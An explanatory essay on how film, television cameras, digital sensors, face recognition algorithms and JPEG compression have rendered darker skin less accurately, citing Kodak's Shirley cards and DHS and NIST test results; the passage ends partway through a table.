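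Accounts differ on who the first Shirley was and when she posed. DeMoulin remembered her as Shirley Page, a studio model for Kodak's new products in the mid-1950s, and said that every later model was also called "The Shirley". Roth dates the first card to the 1940s and thinks the model was probably an office worker at Kodak or the wife of an employee. The later date has some support, because DeMoulin's account is first-hand and a kit for independent laboratories would have had little use before 1954. Kodak may have had an earlier test picture for its own laboratories, which would reconcile the two dates. NPR looked for Page for months and never found her.

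### Two children in one frame

In the 1950s, Kodak had a contract to take school graduation photographs in its home city of Rochester, New York. Roth writes that when dark- and light-skinned children posed together, the darker faces lost their contours and the lighter ones were overexposed. Individual portraits were much better because the photographers knew how to compensate.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the lit side of a light-skinned child's face reflects 40 units of light to the camera and the shaded side reflects 10, while the figures for a darker-skinned child in the next seat are 5 and 1.25. Suppose also that the film can distinguish tones over a sixteenfold range of brightness. Each face covers only a fourfold range, so the film can record either child well alone. Together the faces cover a 32-fold range, from 1.25 to 40, which is more than the film can record.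 If the photographer exposes for the lighter child, the film distinguishes tones from 2.5 to 40, and everything between 1.25 and 2.5 on the darker child's face merges into one patch. Letting in twice as much light shifts the film's range to 1.25–20, which covers the darker child's whole face, but the lighter child's lit cheek loses its detail.

Real film loses detail gradually rather than at a sharp limit, but the information loss follows the same principle as in the clipped readings described earlier. A technician could print the dark patch lighter or warmer, but that would change every point in it together. Taking more class photographs with the same film and lighting would only produce more such patches.

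Other bad school pictures had a simpler cause. Ibarionex Perello, a photographer who attended a Catholic school in Los Angeles in the 1970s, told 99% Invisible that the darker children in his school came out much darker in their pictures than they really were. Each child was photographed alone, so no frame had to capture both light and dark skin. Perello thinks the photographer took one light reading at the start and used the same exposure for everyone. Setting the exposure for each child would have fixed this without changing the film or printer.

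The printing paper could also be at fault. A contributor to *White skin bias in old stock film* recalled a picture of a violin class in which only the teeth of a very dark-skinned student were visible. Exposing for him would have reduced a very pale girl's face to two dots for eyes. Another contributor replied that the negative had probably recorded both faces, because film captures a wider range of brightness than paper. If so, a skilled printer could have brought out both by giving different parts of the paper different amounts of light, but that was too slow for a business printing hundreds of rolls a day. Detail missing from an old print may still survive in the negative.

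The best way to tell the two apart would be to examine the original negatives. The artists Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin instead tested old colour film in 2015, and Chanarin concluded that it "wasn't calibrated to deal with that kind of range of exposure", as Ramirez (2020) reports in *How 20th Century Camera Film Captured a Snapshot of American Bias*. But film loses shadow detail as it ages, so the test may have made the film look worse than it was when new.

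Photographers who understood the problem mostly added light. Priceonomics quotes the director Steve McQueen, who remembers Sidney Poitier sweating through *In the Heat of the Night* under the lamps needed to record his skin on film. Film students learned to rub Vaseline on dark skin to make it reflect more. In apartheid South Africa, officials took identity photographs of Black citizens with a Polaroid camera that had a button to boost the flash. Broomberg says the button added 42% more light, which is also his figure for the extra light black skin absorbs, and he infers from the match that Polaroid designed the button for this purpose. These methods work for one person at a time, but in a mixed group, extra light on the whole scene also overexposes the lighter faces.

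In 1978, according to KALW, the French director Jean-Luc Godard refused to use Kodak film for a project in Mozambique, calling the film racist. Priceonomics tells the story more cautiously ("reportedly") and names the film as Kodachrome. The type of film would matter technically, because Kodachrome is a slide film, and slide films have much less exposure latitude than negative films.

### Chocolate, furniture and new film

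Roth began studying the subject in 1995, when a man who had bought a Kodak processing laboratory complained to her that he could not get a good print of dark skin at any setting. Kodak's instructions did not mention the problem. She then interviewed technical and artistic staff at Kodak and at television networks in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. Her main paper, *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (Roth, 2009), attributes the poor rendering of darker skin tones to a "light-skin bias" in colour film and in the design of digital cameras. Most of the engineers she met said science alone had settled these designs. In the late 1990s, some began to concede that cultural choices had played a part.

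One of Roth's main sources was Earl Kage, who managed Kodak's research studios. He was well placed to know what the company tested, since a 1967 advertisement in the trade magazine Business Screen describes him staging productions to try out experimental films known only by code names. Kage told Roth that parents had complained about graduation photographs but that, as far as he knew, nobody then treated the rendering of Black skin as "a serious problem".

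Complaints from businesses had more effect. Chocolate makers said they could not tell dark, bittersweet and milk chocolate apart in their advertisements, and furniture makers said the same of their stains and wood grains. Roth dates these complaints to the mid-1960s and 1970s and reports that they came from two of Kodak's biggest professional accounts. Kage's staff photographed a great deal of chocolate while trying out modifications. Kodak also wanted to compete with Fuji in Japan and to sell film worldwide.

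The accounts disagree about which films resulted and when.

| Account | Films | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ZUM (Roth) | Vericolor III for professionals, then Gold Max for consumers | early 1980s, then the 1990s |
| Priceonomics | Kodacolor VR-G, later Kodacolor Gold | 1986 |
| Ramirez | new formulas in development, then Kodak Gold on sale | late 1970s, then the 1980s |
| 99% Invisible | changes to existing films, then Gold Max | by the 1980s, then later |

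Some of the confusion arises because Kodak sold several generations of film as Gold. The accounts are compatible if improvements spread over about two decades, with professional film first. Vericolor III was for wedding photographers, who had to capture a white dress and a black suit in one picture. Kodak says the film's "soft toe" and moderate contrast preserved detail in both highlights and shadows. A soft toe is a gentle bend at the dark end of the film's response curve, so deep shadows still differ a little in density. Many photographers also rated the film at 125 instead of its official speed of 160, which gave it 28% more light and moved the shadows further from the toe.

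Richard Wien, who managed the laboratory behind these films, told Roth in 1997 that Gold Max could "photograph the details of a dark horse in low light". Priceonomics connects the same phrase with VR-G, a decade earlier. Roth suspects that the phrase was a coded way to tell customers that the film suited darker skin without admitting that earlier films had not. However, Kodak also addressed Black customers openly at the time. Its 1987 advertisement for VR-G, *The Color of Life*, celebrated Black history as a "vibrant story to be continued", but included nothing about how the film rendered skin.

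The reference cards changed last. In 1996 and 1997, Kodak produced two cards that each showed a Black, a white and an Asian woman, although Roth notes that all three had rather pale complexions. Laboratories took some time to adopt them, probably because technicians were used to the old ones. Digital cameras soon made both the old and the new cards obsolete.

### Television and the camera with two memories

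Television engineers also adjusted their equipment to a face. Jan Kasoff, a cameraman on *Saturday Night Live*, told Roth that after checking grey scales and colour cards, a good engineer would make the final adjustments with a "colour girl" standing in front of the cameras. She was always white. Taylor and Lent's *BBC Test Card No. 61 (Flesh Tone Reference)* describes a British substitute for a live model, a high-quality print of one model's face that engineers used to match a group of cameras by eye. Matching the cameras prevents the colours from jumping when a programme cuts between them, but cameras matched on one face can all reproduce another face inaccurately. PhotoShelter's *Color Film was Built for White People. Can Film Be Racist?* (2015) quotes Toru Hasegawa, a video engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, complaining to Roth that American television was biased against Japanese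 skin tones.

The problem became obvious when people with very different skin tones appeared on camera together. Whoopi Goldberg, a dark-skinned American actress, needed different camera settings from pale-skinned guests. For a while, crews filmed each person with a separate camera and combined the pictures in the control room. In the early 1990s, a team at Philips in the Netherlands, working with the Japanese company Ikegami, built a prototype camera that stored separate settings for darker and lighter skin.

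Two memories could solve the problem because the fault was mostly in the colour balance. Goldberg looked right on a camera with the correct settings, so the camera could capture the detail. As with the invented medical test that read one point too high for one group, no single correction could suit everyone, but two could. A second memory would not have helped the children in the class photograph, because the film had recorded no detail to correct.

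### What former Kodak staff and photographers dispute

Former employees reject the claim that Kodak tested its film only on white women. Shanebrook says that the models changed over the years and eventually included people with a range of complexions. The former engineer who posts on Photrio as Photo Engineer told Brown that his colleagues picked a freckled redhead, a brunette from central Europe and an African American woman, and that they also photographed Asian subjects. In *White skin bias in old stock film*, he explains that they put up to three skin types in one picture to check that a single printer setting suited them all, which is a good test for the fault that parents had noticed. He posted an example with the faces covered. Another member said that he could not tell which of the three women was African American, and the engineer answered that the difference was clear in the original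 scan.

Jim Lyon, who joined Kodak's photo technology division in the 1970s, told NPR that he started using Black models heavily in testing and that the idea "caught on very quickly". This suggests that such testing was not routine in his division before he arrived. By his account, the company recognised that the all-white cards were a problem.

All of these memories concern tests inside Kodak, while Roth's criticism concerns the cards that laboratories received, so both can be right. According to *Shirley Cards*, an entry on a New York University website, the cards showed only white women until 1996. Kage's statement is harder to reconcile with the engineer's. The two may have been thinking of different years, or Kodak may have photographed dark-skinned models for a long time without treating poor results as a reason to change the film.

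They also disagree about who worked at Kodak. Williams doubts that many Black people took part in its senior decisions, whereas the engineer remembers quite a few African Americans on the research staff in the 1960s and 1970s, including a general manager. A 1973 Kodak advertisement, *If you asked us what this employee does, we couldn't tell you*, supports his account of the research staff. It profiles an organic chemist from North Carolina A&T, a historically Black university, who joined the company in 1969 and worked on film emulsions. None of this shows whether those employees could influence which faces went on the cards.

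Other critics think physics is enough to explain the pictures, because dark skin reflects less light, early colour film had little exposure latitude, and careless photographers underexposed their shots. One cinematographer on Photrio argued that if there had been film for white people and film for Black people, he would have stocked both. A reader of Mueller with 30 years' experience found it absurd that Kodak would have held back shadow detail until furniture makers asked for it, arguing that the company had always wanted more range.

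These objections are strongest against the idea that Kodak designed film to exclude anyone, which Roth does not claim. She attributes the problem to engineers who gave little thought to race. Film with limited latitude records light and dark skin unequally even if nobody intends it, because an exposure that suits light skin pushes dark skin towards the toe. But limited latitude doesn't explain why the cards showed only light-skinned women for four decades. Engineers also knew that skin reflectance varies. *Color and Reflectance of Human Flesh* (1953) reports measurements of people with various complexions and suntans, which the researchers used to work out how a light reading from a face should determine the exposure.

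Taste also influenced film design. *Quality of Color Reproduction* (1951) recommends varying the production controls, measuring the colours and asking people to judge the pictures, because the best reproduction depends on human judgement as well as on the process. The results therefore depend on who the judges are and whose faces are in the pictures.

The main open question is whether Kodak could have made a film with more shadow detail in the 1950s at a price ordinary customers would pay. Roth argues that designers could have extended the range earlier if they had seen the need. Her evidence comes mostly from interviews conducted decades later, and improvements in the 1980s could reflect general progress in chemistry as well as pressure from customers. Kodak's design records and the characteristic curves of its films from each decade would be better evidence than later interviews.

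### How the fault came to light

Parents noticed the fault in colour film when they saw that their children's faces were missing from finished pictures. Ramirez dates the complaints of Black mothers to the years after the Supreme Court ordered schools to desegregate in 1954, when Black and white children began to appear side by side in class photographs. In segregated schools, a photographer could choose one exposure to suit the whole group, so the film's narrow range rarely showed. Chocolate and furniture makers later noticed the same weakness in advertisements. Their products were dark and close in shade, and they knew how each one should look, so a tray of chocolates was a harder test of shadow detail than a portrait of a light-skinned woman. These companies also bought so much film that Kodak did not want to lose their business.

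Kodak's calibration was unlikely to reveal the problem, however carefully laboratories followed it. Technicians compared two prints of Shirley made from the same kind of film, so any detail the film could not record was missing from both and the prints matched. Her skin was also light enough to fall above the toe, and she was alone in the frame, so the picture did not test whether the film could record faces of very different skin tones together. The grey scale beside her included dark tones, but flat, evenly lit patches do not show whether the film can record the shape of a shaded cheek.

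A card with one dark-skinned woman would have helped technicians balance the printer's colours for dark skin. It probably would not have revealed the film's narrow range, because a studio photographer would have lit and exposed the picture for her skin. To reveal that fault, Kodak needed to put people with very light and very dark skin in the same frame, as happened by accident in the class photographs.

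Test charts for digital cameras have had a similar problem. *Toward Fair and Accurate Camera Testing* (Borek, Limbocker and Monk, 2026) points out that these charts have traditionally had only a few skin tones, usually as flat patches of colour. Modern cameras often set exposure, colour balance and focus by finding a face, so a chart without one leaves those functions untested. Two of the three researchers work for Imatest, a camera-testing company.

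## Digital cameras and face recognition

Unlike film, a digital camera that sets its exposure and colour balance from a face can adapt to each person. Some early products failed because the software could not find the face. In 2009, Hewlett-Packard launched a webcam that it advertised as able to follow a user's face. ZUM recounts that customers soon discovered it followed light-skinned people but did not react to people with darker skin. Nikon's Coolpix S630 kept showing Asian customers the message "Did someone blink?" when they used its face detection.

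In the same essay, Lorna Roth blames designers who did not imagine the full range of their customers, rather than the technology's limits. Hewlett-Packard said at the time that its software looked for contrast between the eyes and the upper cheeks and nose, and could work poorly when there was too little light on the face. Both explanations are plausible, and they call for different remedies, because training on more varied faces can correct poor software but not a lack of light.

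### Light, noise and automatic exposure

Light arrives in separate packets, called photons, at random moments. A point on the sensor that collects *N* photons on average will sometimes collect a few more and sometimes a few less, and the typical variation is √*N*. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the brightness with this random variation:

N / √N = √N

If a patch of light skin sends 1,600 photons to one point on the sensor, the signal-to-noise ratio is 40, so the reading typically varies by 2.5%. Skin that reflects a quarter as much light sends 400 photons, which gives a ratio of 20 and a variation of 5%. Even a perfect camera would have this problem, because the noise comes from the light itself.

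Brightening the picture afterwards doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio, because the software multiplies the noise along with the signal. If it makes 400 photons look like 1,600, a variation of 20 becomes a variation of 80 and the ratio is still 20. To double the ratio, the camera has to collect four times as much light, through a brighter lamp, a wider lens opening or a longer exposure.

Real sensors also add electronic noise, which stays roughly constant however little light arrives. If it equals 10 photons, the two ratios in the example fall slightly, to 39 and 18. In a room with a sixteenth of the light, they would be about 7 and 2. The darker face's ratio is then less than a third of the lighter one's instead of about half, so the relative gap is wider in dim rooms.

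Automatic exposure can make this worse. The camera measures the brightness of the scene (metering). In the simplest method, it averages the whole frame and sets the exposure so that the average comes out as middle grey, the tone of a photographer's grey card, which reflects 18% of the light that hits it.

Suppose a person stands in front of a pale wall that reflects 80% of the light and fills three quarters of the frame, while their face fills the rest and reflects 10%. The average reflectance is 62.5%, so the camera reduces the exposure until 62.5% records as 18%, or middle grey. The face then records at 2.9%, about a sixth as bright as middle grey. A face that reflects 40% would record at 10.3% in front of the same wall. The exposure is almost the same for both people because the wall fills most of the frame. Both faces are underexposed, but the darker one is much further from middle grey.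 If a middle-grey point collects 1,800 photons, the signal-to-noise ratio is 17 for the darker face and 32 for the lighter one.

Metering on the face alone would give each person's face 1,800 photons and a signal-to-noise ratio of 42. The wall behind the darker person would turn plain white, but that doesn't matter for face recognition. However, the camera can only meter on a face it has found. If its software misses dark faces, the camera also underexposes them, which makes them even harder to find. The darker face also needs about six times the light it got from whole-frame metering, and a longer exposure to collect it would blur a moving person. When two people with very different skin tones share a frame, one exposure has to serve both, as in the class photographs on film.

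### Eleven cameras and one matching program

To compare two pictures, a face recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers, calculates a similarity score from the two lists and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A missed match occurs when two pictures of the same person score below the threshold, and a false match occurs when pictures of two different people reach it.

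The US Department of Homeland Security has run yearly tests of commercial systems since 2018, using volunteers in simulated conditions of use. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) analysed the 2018 test. The same diverse group of 363 people used each of eleven commercial camera systems in a controlled environment. One leading commercial algorithm then compared all the pictures with reference photographs. The researchers recorded how long each person took and the similarity scores for pairs of pictures of the same person.

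They also estimated how much light each person's skin reflected relative to the others, using enrolment photographs instead of those from the cameras under test. They then fitted linear models to see how reflectance, gender, age, height, glasses and self-identified race related to the results.

Skin reflectance had the strongest linear effect. People with darker skin took longer and received lower scores, and reflectance predicted these differences better than race did. Other characteristics also mattered, but only the effect of reflectance on accuracy varied between camera systems. It was largest for the least accurate systems and almost negligible for the most accurate one.

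The same algorithm compared all the pictures, so its training data alone cannot explain why dark skin had a large effect with some cameras and a tiny one with another. The best system also shows that commercial cameras could already photograph dark skin well enough for that algorithm in 2018. Training may still have mattered, because an algorithm trained on many dim pictures of dark-skinned people might have coped better with the weaker cameras. The study also measured scores, and a lower score causes a missed match only if it falls below the threshold.

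### Later tests and faces that the software never found

Sirotin and Vemury (2021), from the same group, presented results for 148 combinations of cameras and algorithms, using 422 volunteers from the 2019 test and 560 from the 2020 test. For each combination, they built a statistical model that kept only the characteristics that helped to predict the scores. Lightness of the face remained in 61% of the models and race in 6%, and every model with race also included lightness. In its August 2023 report, the group found lower same-person scores for darker skin in 57% of its models and an effect of glasses in 96%, according to Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain*.

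By then the algorithms had improved greatly. Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) reports that Yevgeniy Sirotin, who led the research, said the remaining errors generally came from the cameras. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* reports that Homeland Security's own review of the systems it uses found that they worked more than 99% of the time on average.

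An average can hide a system's failures on one group. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) had 624 volunteers use two photo kiosks that were about to go into wide use (*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*). Kiosk A failed to get a usable picture of two people, and kiosk B failed with 44. After adjusting for age, glasses and head coverings, they estimated that kiosk B would fail for 8.0% of people with the darkest skin in the sample and 0.45% of those with the lightest.

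Kiosk B found faces with an old method from OpenCV, a free software library that developers download over half a million times a day. The method slides a window across the picture and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, because, for example, the eyes are usually darker than the cheeks. The researchers suspected this software, so they ran it and two other free face detectors on kiosk A's pictures and on photographs that staff had taken in controlled conditions.

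| Face detector | Missed faces, controlled photographs | Missed faces, kiosk A's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, older method | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib, older method | 0% | 4.02% |
| Newer neural network | 0% | 0% |

On the kiosk pictures, the older OpenCV method's estimated failure rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. Skin lightness predicted failures better than race did. The Dlib detector was more sensitive to height, perhaps because the camera photographed tall people at an unusual angle.

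All three detectors received the same pictures, and the neural network found every face, so the pictures contained enough detail to find them. For this task, the distortion was recoverable, and better software corrected it with no change to the camera. But finding a face takes much less detail than telling two similar people apart, so the result does not show that the pictures were good enough for matching.

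The results on the controlled photographs also show how such software could reach the market. A developer who tested OpenCV only on those photographs would have seen an error rate of about a third of one percent and no sign of a difference between groups. A test on ordinary kiosk pictures could also have missed the problem if most of the people pictured had light skin.

### Why missed matches and false matches differ

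The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms from developers around the world. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes differences in missed matches largely to photography. Missed matches can result from underexposing dark-skinned people, overexposing fair-skinned people, or placing the camera at the wrong height for someone very tall or short. Differences in false matches, however, appear even in excellent photographs. They arise when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to strangers from one group than to strangers from another, which can happen if its developers trained it on too few people from the first group.

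NIST's 2019 results fit this explanation. According to a summary reproduced in Explore AI Ethics (2019), missed matches in lower-quality border-crossing photographs were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. The pattern was different for police mugshots, and NIST attributed the difference to equipment standardised to take good pictures of people of all races.

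Leading algorithms now handle poor pictures much better. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes a test using a database that held a 2004 portrait of him and pictures of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms found the portrait when given earlier or later pictures of him, including one with his face in shadow and one in profile. He lists very poor image quality, ageing, childhood and injury among the remaining causes of error. Better software can therefore use a dim picture if it still contains the necessary detail.

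False match rates still vary widely between groups, much more than missed match rates do, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides from December 2025. False matches are generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the very young and the old, although some algorithms are exceptions. Even with high-quality photographs, one 2023 algorithm falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, but Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72.

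Such rates matter most when a system searches a large database, because each search makes many comparisons. NIST gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men, with no matches between the sexes. A search for a woman who isn't in the database then has about a 20% chance of a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though the database has fewer women. False matches can also do more harm than missed matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026.

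Camera faults and algorithm faults overlap, because badly exposed pictures can also cause false matches. If two faces have both lost detail, little remains to distinguish them. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, tested this on 127,319 mugshot-style photographs. Average facial skin brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), was 139 for African American men, 144 for African American women, 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women. The researchers sorted the photographs by brightness, treated the darkest 5% and the brightest 5% as badly exposed, and compared pictures of different people within each demographic group.

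The researchers used ArcFace, a widely used method from published research, and an unnamed commercial algorithm. For each, they set the threshold so that Caucasian men had one false match in 10,000 comparisons. The table gives false matches per million comparisons. "Badly exposed" means that both pictures in a comparison were among the brightest 5% for Caucasian people, or among the darkest 5% for African American people.

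| Group | ArcFace, medium brightness | ArcFace, badly exposed | Commercial, medium brightness | Commercial, badly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | 96 | 255 | 96 | 166 |
| Caucasian women | 359 | 1,014 | 528 | 921 |
| African American men | 374 | 462 | 34 | 51 |
| African American women | 3,273 | 5,188 | 263 | 285 |

Badly exposed photographs had more false matches in every group and with both algorithms. But the gaps between groups depended much more on the algorithm than on exposure. At medium brightness, ArcFace falsely matched African American women nine times as often as Caucasian women, while the commercial algorithm falsely matched them half as often as Caucasian women. Both algorithms received the same photographs, so photography cannot explain why the gap reversed.

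The categories are also imperfect, because a correctly exposed photograph of someone with very dark skin may fall among the darkest 5%. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by the same research group, which separated skin tone from race by comparing African American men with one another. Three observers rated the skin in each photograph from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and the researchers then checked which tones appeared among the pairs of different men with the highest similarity scores. Wu and colleagues report no clear evidence of more false matches for darker skin.

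The case for a camera effect is stronger for pictures of the same person. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the same-person scores of Caucasian and African American women using d′, the distance between the averages of two sets of scores in units of their spread. Matching the two groups' pictures for typical brightness reduced the gap by up to 46.8%, and matching the whole range of brightness within the face reduced it by up to 57.6%. Scores improved for both groups as the gap narrowed.

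### What balanced training data has changed

If too few training examples of a group cause false matches, algorithms from developers in different countries should differ in their false matches. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that most algorithms gave more false matches for East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but some algorithms from developers in Asia did not. Grother's 2026 overview similarly reports that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

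Some algorithms developed in China do not have the higher false positive rates for East Asian faces that NIST found in many others. This is good evidence that the higher rates are not an unavoidable result of how East Asian faces look in photographs. But it is only indirect evidence about training data, because NIST tests finished algorithms without seeing their training data. Developers in China may also have chosen designs and settings that suit the people they expect to serve.

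Face recognition is usually less accurate for women than for men, and a common explanation is that training sets contain fewer women. ArcFace's training set, for example, was only about 27% female. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), Vítor Albiero and colleagues tested this explanation by training two networks on sets with equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of pictures of each. The gap narrowed on one test set. But with both networks, the similarity scores for two pictures of the same person and for pictures of two different people were still closer together for women than for men, so women remained harder to tell apart.

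In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero and colleagues trained networks on seven mixes of men and women and found that balanced training did not give balanced accuracy. One possible reason is that women's appearance changes more between photographs. In Sirotin and Vemury's data, men had higher scores in 46% of the models when the reference picture came from an earlier day. With good reference pictures from the same day, gender mattered in fewer than half as many models. A 2023 review of the subject adds hairstyle as a possible cause, since hair can affect how much of the face is visible to the camera.

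Evidence on race also suggests that having more training images of a group does not always make recognition more accurate for it. Biometric Update's *Report indicates facial biometric accuracy improving but image quality could help further* describes a research team's network whose training set had an estimated five or six pictures of Caucasian people for each picture of an African American. The network still separated same-person from different-person scores better for African Americans.

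Such a network can still give African Americans more false matches, because a system normally uses one threshold for everyone. Suppose that pictures of two strangers score 0.10 on average in group A and 0.20 in group B, while two pictures of the same person score 0.70 in A and 0.85 in B. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08. The network distinguishes people better in B, where the averages are 0.65 apart instead of 0.60. But with a threshold of 0.40, it falsely matches strangers about once in 11,000 comparisons in A and once in 160 in B. Raising the threshold to 0.50 for B alone would give both groups the same false match rate, and B would still have fewer missed matches than A.

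This resembles the invented medical test that read one point too high for one group, except that here the input is sound and the algorithm shifts the scores. Correcting the shift requires knowing each person's group, and NIST notes that a system usually cannot change its settings according to who is in the picture. NIST therefore recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false match rate. In the example, a threshold of 0.50 for everyone would raise A's missed matches from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 160. It would do the most harm to people whose scores are already low because of a badly exposed picture. A training fault that affects one group can therefore worsen the effects of a camera fault on another.

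### Measuring skin tone

Many of these results depend on measurements of skin colour, which can be flawed. Raters often use the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight rather than its colour. Wu and colleagues warn that raters who judge pictures of celebrities may recognise the person and let their knowledge of that person's race affect the rating.

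Skin brightness measured from a photograph depends on the lighting and exposure as well as the skin. If a camera underexposes someone, their skin will measure as darker than it is, and a researcher might attribute a low score to dark skin when bad exposure caused it. The 2019 Homeland Security study reduced this risk by using the enrolment pictures. The 2025 study avoided it by averaging readings from a calibrated colour meter pressed against both temples of each volunteer.

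Even an accurate meter can mislead researchers if they keep only one of its values. The 2025 study used L\*, which measures lightness from black to white. The same standard colour system has two other values, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow, so two people can have the same L\* although one has redder skin and the other has yellower skin. A camera with poor colour correction might make one of them look natural and the other greenish, and a study that recorded only lightness could not detect the difference.

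A straight-line analysis from light to dark skin can also miss problems at both ends. If a system fails for 5% of people with very light skin, 5% of people with very dark skin and 1% of everyone in between, a straight line through these results would be almost flat, which would suggest that skin tone doesn't matter. Sirotin and Vemury found a similar pattern in some systems, where scores were lower for people whose skin was lighter or darker than average.

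The Monk Skin Tone scale, which Google released in 2022, has ten shades instead of six. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed it to represent a wider range of people. The extra shades make it easier to notice when a product works for medium-brown skin but not for very dark skin. But it is still a scale from light to dark, so a rater who applies it to a photograph judges the camera's exposure as well as the person's skin.

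### Better pictures at the camera

Google applied some of these ideas in Real Tone, a set of changes to the camera software of its Pixel 6 phones in 2021. Google added many more portraits of people of colour to the pictures it used to develop the software. It also adjusted how the camera finds faces, sets exposure, corrects colour and handles stray light, which can wash out dark skin. Real Tone combines more balanced data with a better camera, because the more varied pictures help to tune the camera as well as to train a model.

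Google judged the results by how portraits looked, which doesn't show whether they help face recognition. The two aims can conflict because a faithful portrait of a dark-skinned person should be dark, but a matching program works best when the face is bright enough to show fine detail. A camera can do both by collecting plenty of light and then darkening the portrait in software, since the signal-to-noise ratio depends on the light collected. Testing either aim independently would require photographing the same people with several phones and in several kinds of light, as the Homeland Security researchers did with their eleven cameras.

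Wu and colleagues recommend that passport offices and other places that control the lighting adjust it for each person until the brightness of the face falls within a target range. This range gave the best accuracy for all four groups in their data. Sirotin and Vemury suggest adjusting the lights and the camera's position, and asking people to remove glasses. Cook and colleagues recommend retiring old face detectors from software libraries when better ones are just as easy to use.

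Many systems also reject pictures that fail a quality check. This reduces missed matches only if the system then takes a better picture. At kiosk B, many pictures failed the built-in check, and the people in them counted as failures to acquire. A system can correct a dark picture by taking another with more light, but if it repeats the same exposure, it will probably reject the same person again.

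## Image compression

Most photographs go through lossy compression, which discards detail, before a recognition model receives them. The most common image codec is still JPEG, which dates from 1992. It applies the same rules to every picture, but the detail it discards can matter more in some faces than in others.

### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. The brightness is a weighted sum:

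Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

The colour values record how far blue and red differ from that brightness. People see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour, so most JPEG software stores colour at a lower resolution, a step called *chroma subsampling*. In the usual setting, 4:2:0, each square of four pixels keeps its four brightness values but shares one pair of colour values, so twelve numbers become six. In the 4:4:4 setting, every pixel keeps its own colour values.

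Next, JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 values and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns. One pattern is flat and gives the block's average. The others range from a gentle slope across the block to a fine checkerboard. This step loses almost no information, because adding the patterns in the right amounts recreates the block.

JPEG loses information mainly through rounding. It divides the amount of each pattern by a number called the step and rounds the result to a whole number. If the amount is 58 and the step is 11, the file stores 5, and the decompressed picture has 55. If the amount is less than half a step, the file stores zero and the pattern disappears from the block.

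The JPEG standard, published by ISO/IEC (1993), gives example quantization steps for brightness that run from 10 for a coarse pattern to 121 for a fine one. They come from experiments on what people can see. The standard warns that they may not suit a particular application, but much JPEG software still uses them. The common libjpeg library applies them unchanged at quality 50 and multiplies them by five at quality 10 and by ten at quality 5, up to a maximum of 255. Because the steps were based on human vision, they may remove detail that a viewer would not miss but a recognition model relies on.

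### Why dark areas lose faint detail first

Suppose a faint crease makes the left half of a block slightly lighter than the right half. The table shows one such block on brightly lit light skin and another on dark skin. Brightness is stored on a scale from 0 to 255, and the left half is about 8% brighter in both blocks. Stored values follow a curve instead of rising in direct proportion to light, but equal ratios of light still give roughly equal ratios of stored values.

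| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, left half and right half | 208 and 192 | 78 and 72 |
| Amount of the main left-to-right pattern | 58.0 | 21.7 |
| Stored value at quality 50 (step 11) | 5 | 2 |
| Stored value at quality 10 (step 55) | 1 | 0 |

At quality 50, the crease survives in both blocks. At quality 10, the light block decodes to a smooth slope that falls by about 19 levels from left to right, and the dark block decodes to a flat one. The dark block's file is then identical to that of a block with no crease, so the information about the crease is lost.

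The rounding does not depend on the block's brightness. At quality 10, it removes any difference between the two halves smaller than about 7.6 levels. That is less than 4% of the light block's brightness but about 10% of the dark block's.

Exposure therefore affects how much detail compression preserves. If the camera had recorded the dark block twice as bright, at 156 and 144, the pattern would have had a strength of 43.5 and the file would have stored a 1. Doubling the brightness after compression would only make the flat block brighter.

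### Compressed faces and skin type

Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022), in *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, tested whether compression harms recognition more for some faces. They used Racial Faces in the Wild, a public set of face photographs, and grouped the faces by skin type (on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale), eyelids, nose, lips, hair type and hair colour instead of by race. For each category, the model had to decide whether the two pictures in each of 6,000 pairs showed the same person. Half the pairs were true matches, so guessing would score 50%.

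The researchers trained ArcFace on pictures of 28,000 people, 7,000 from each of four groups (African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian). They compressed the test pictures to JPEG quality 95, 15, 10 and 5, choosing the three lowest settings because picture quality fell fastest in that range. They also trained separate models on pictures compressed to the same level as the test pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

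| Skin type | Original pictures | Quality 15 | Quality 10 | Quality 5 | Quality 5, model trained at quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 92.9 | 86.9 | 84.7 | 72.4 | 79.6 |
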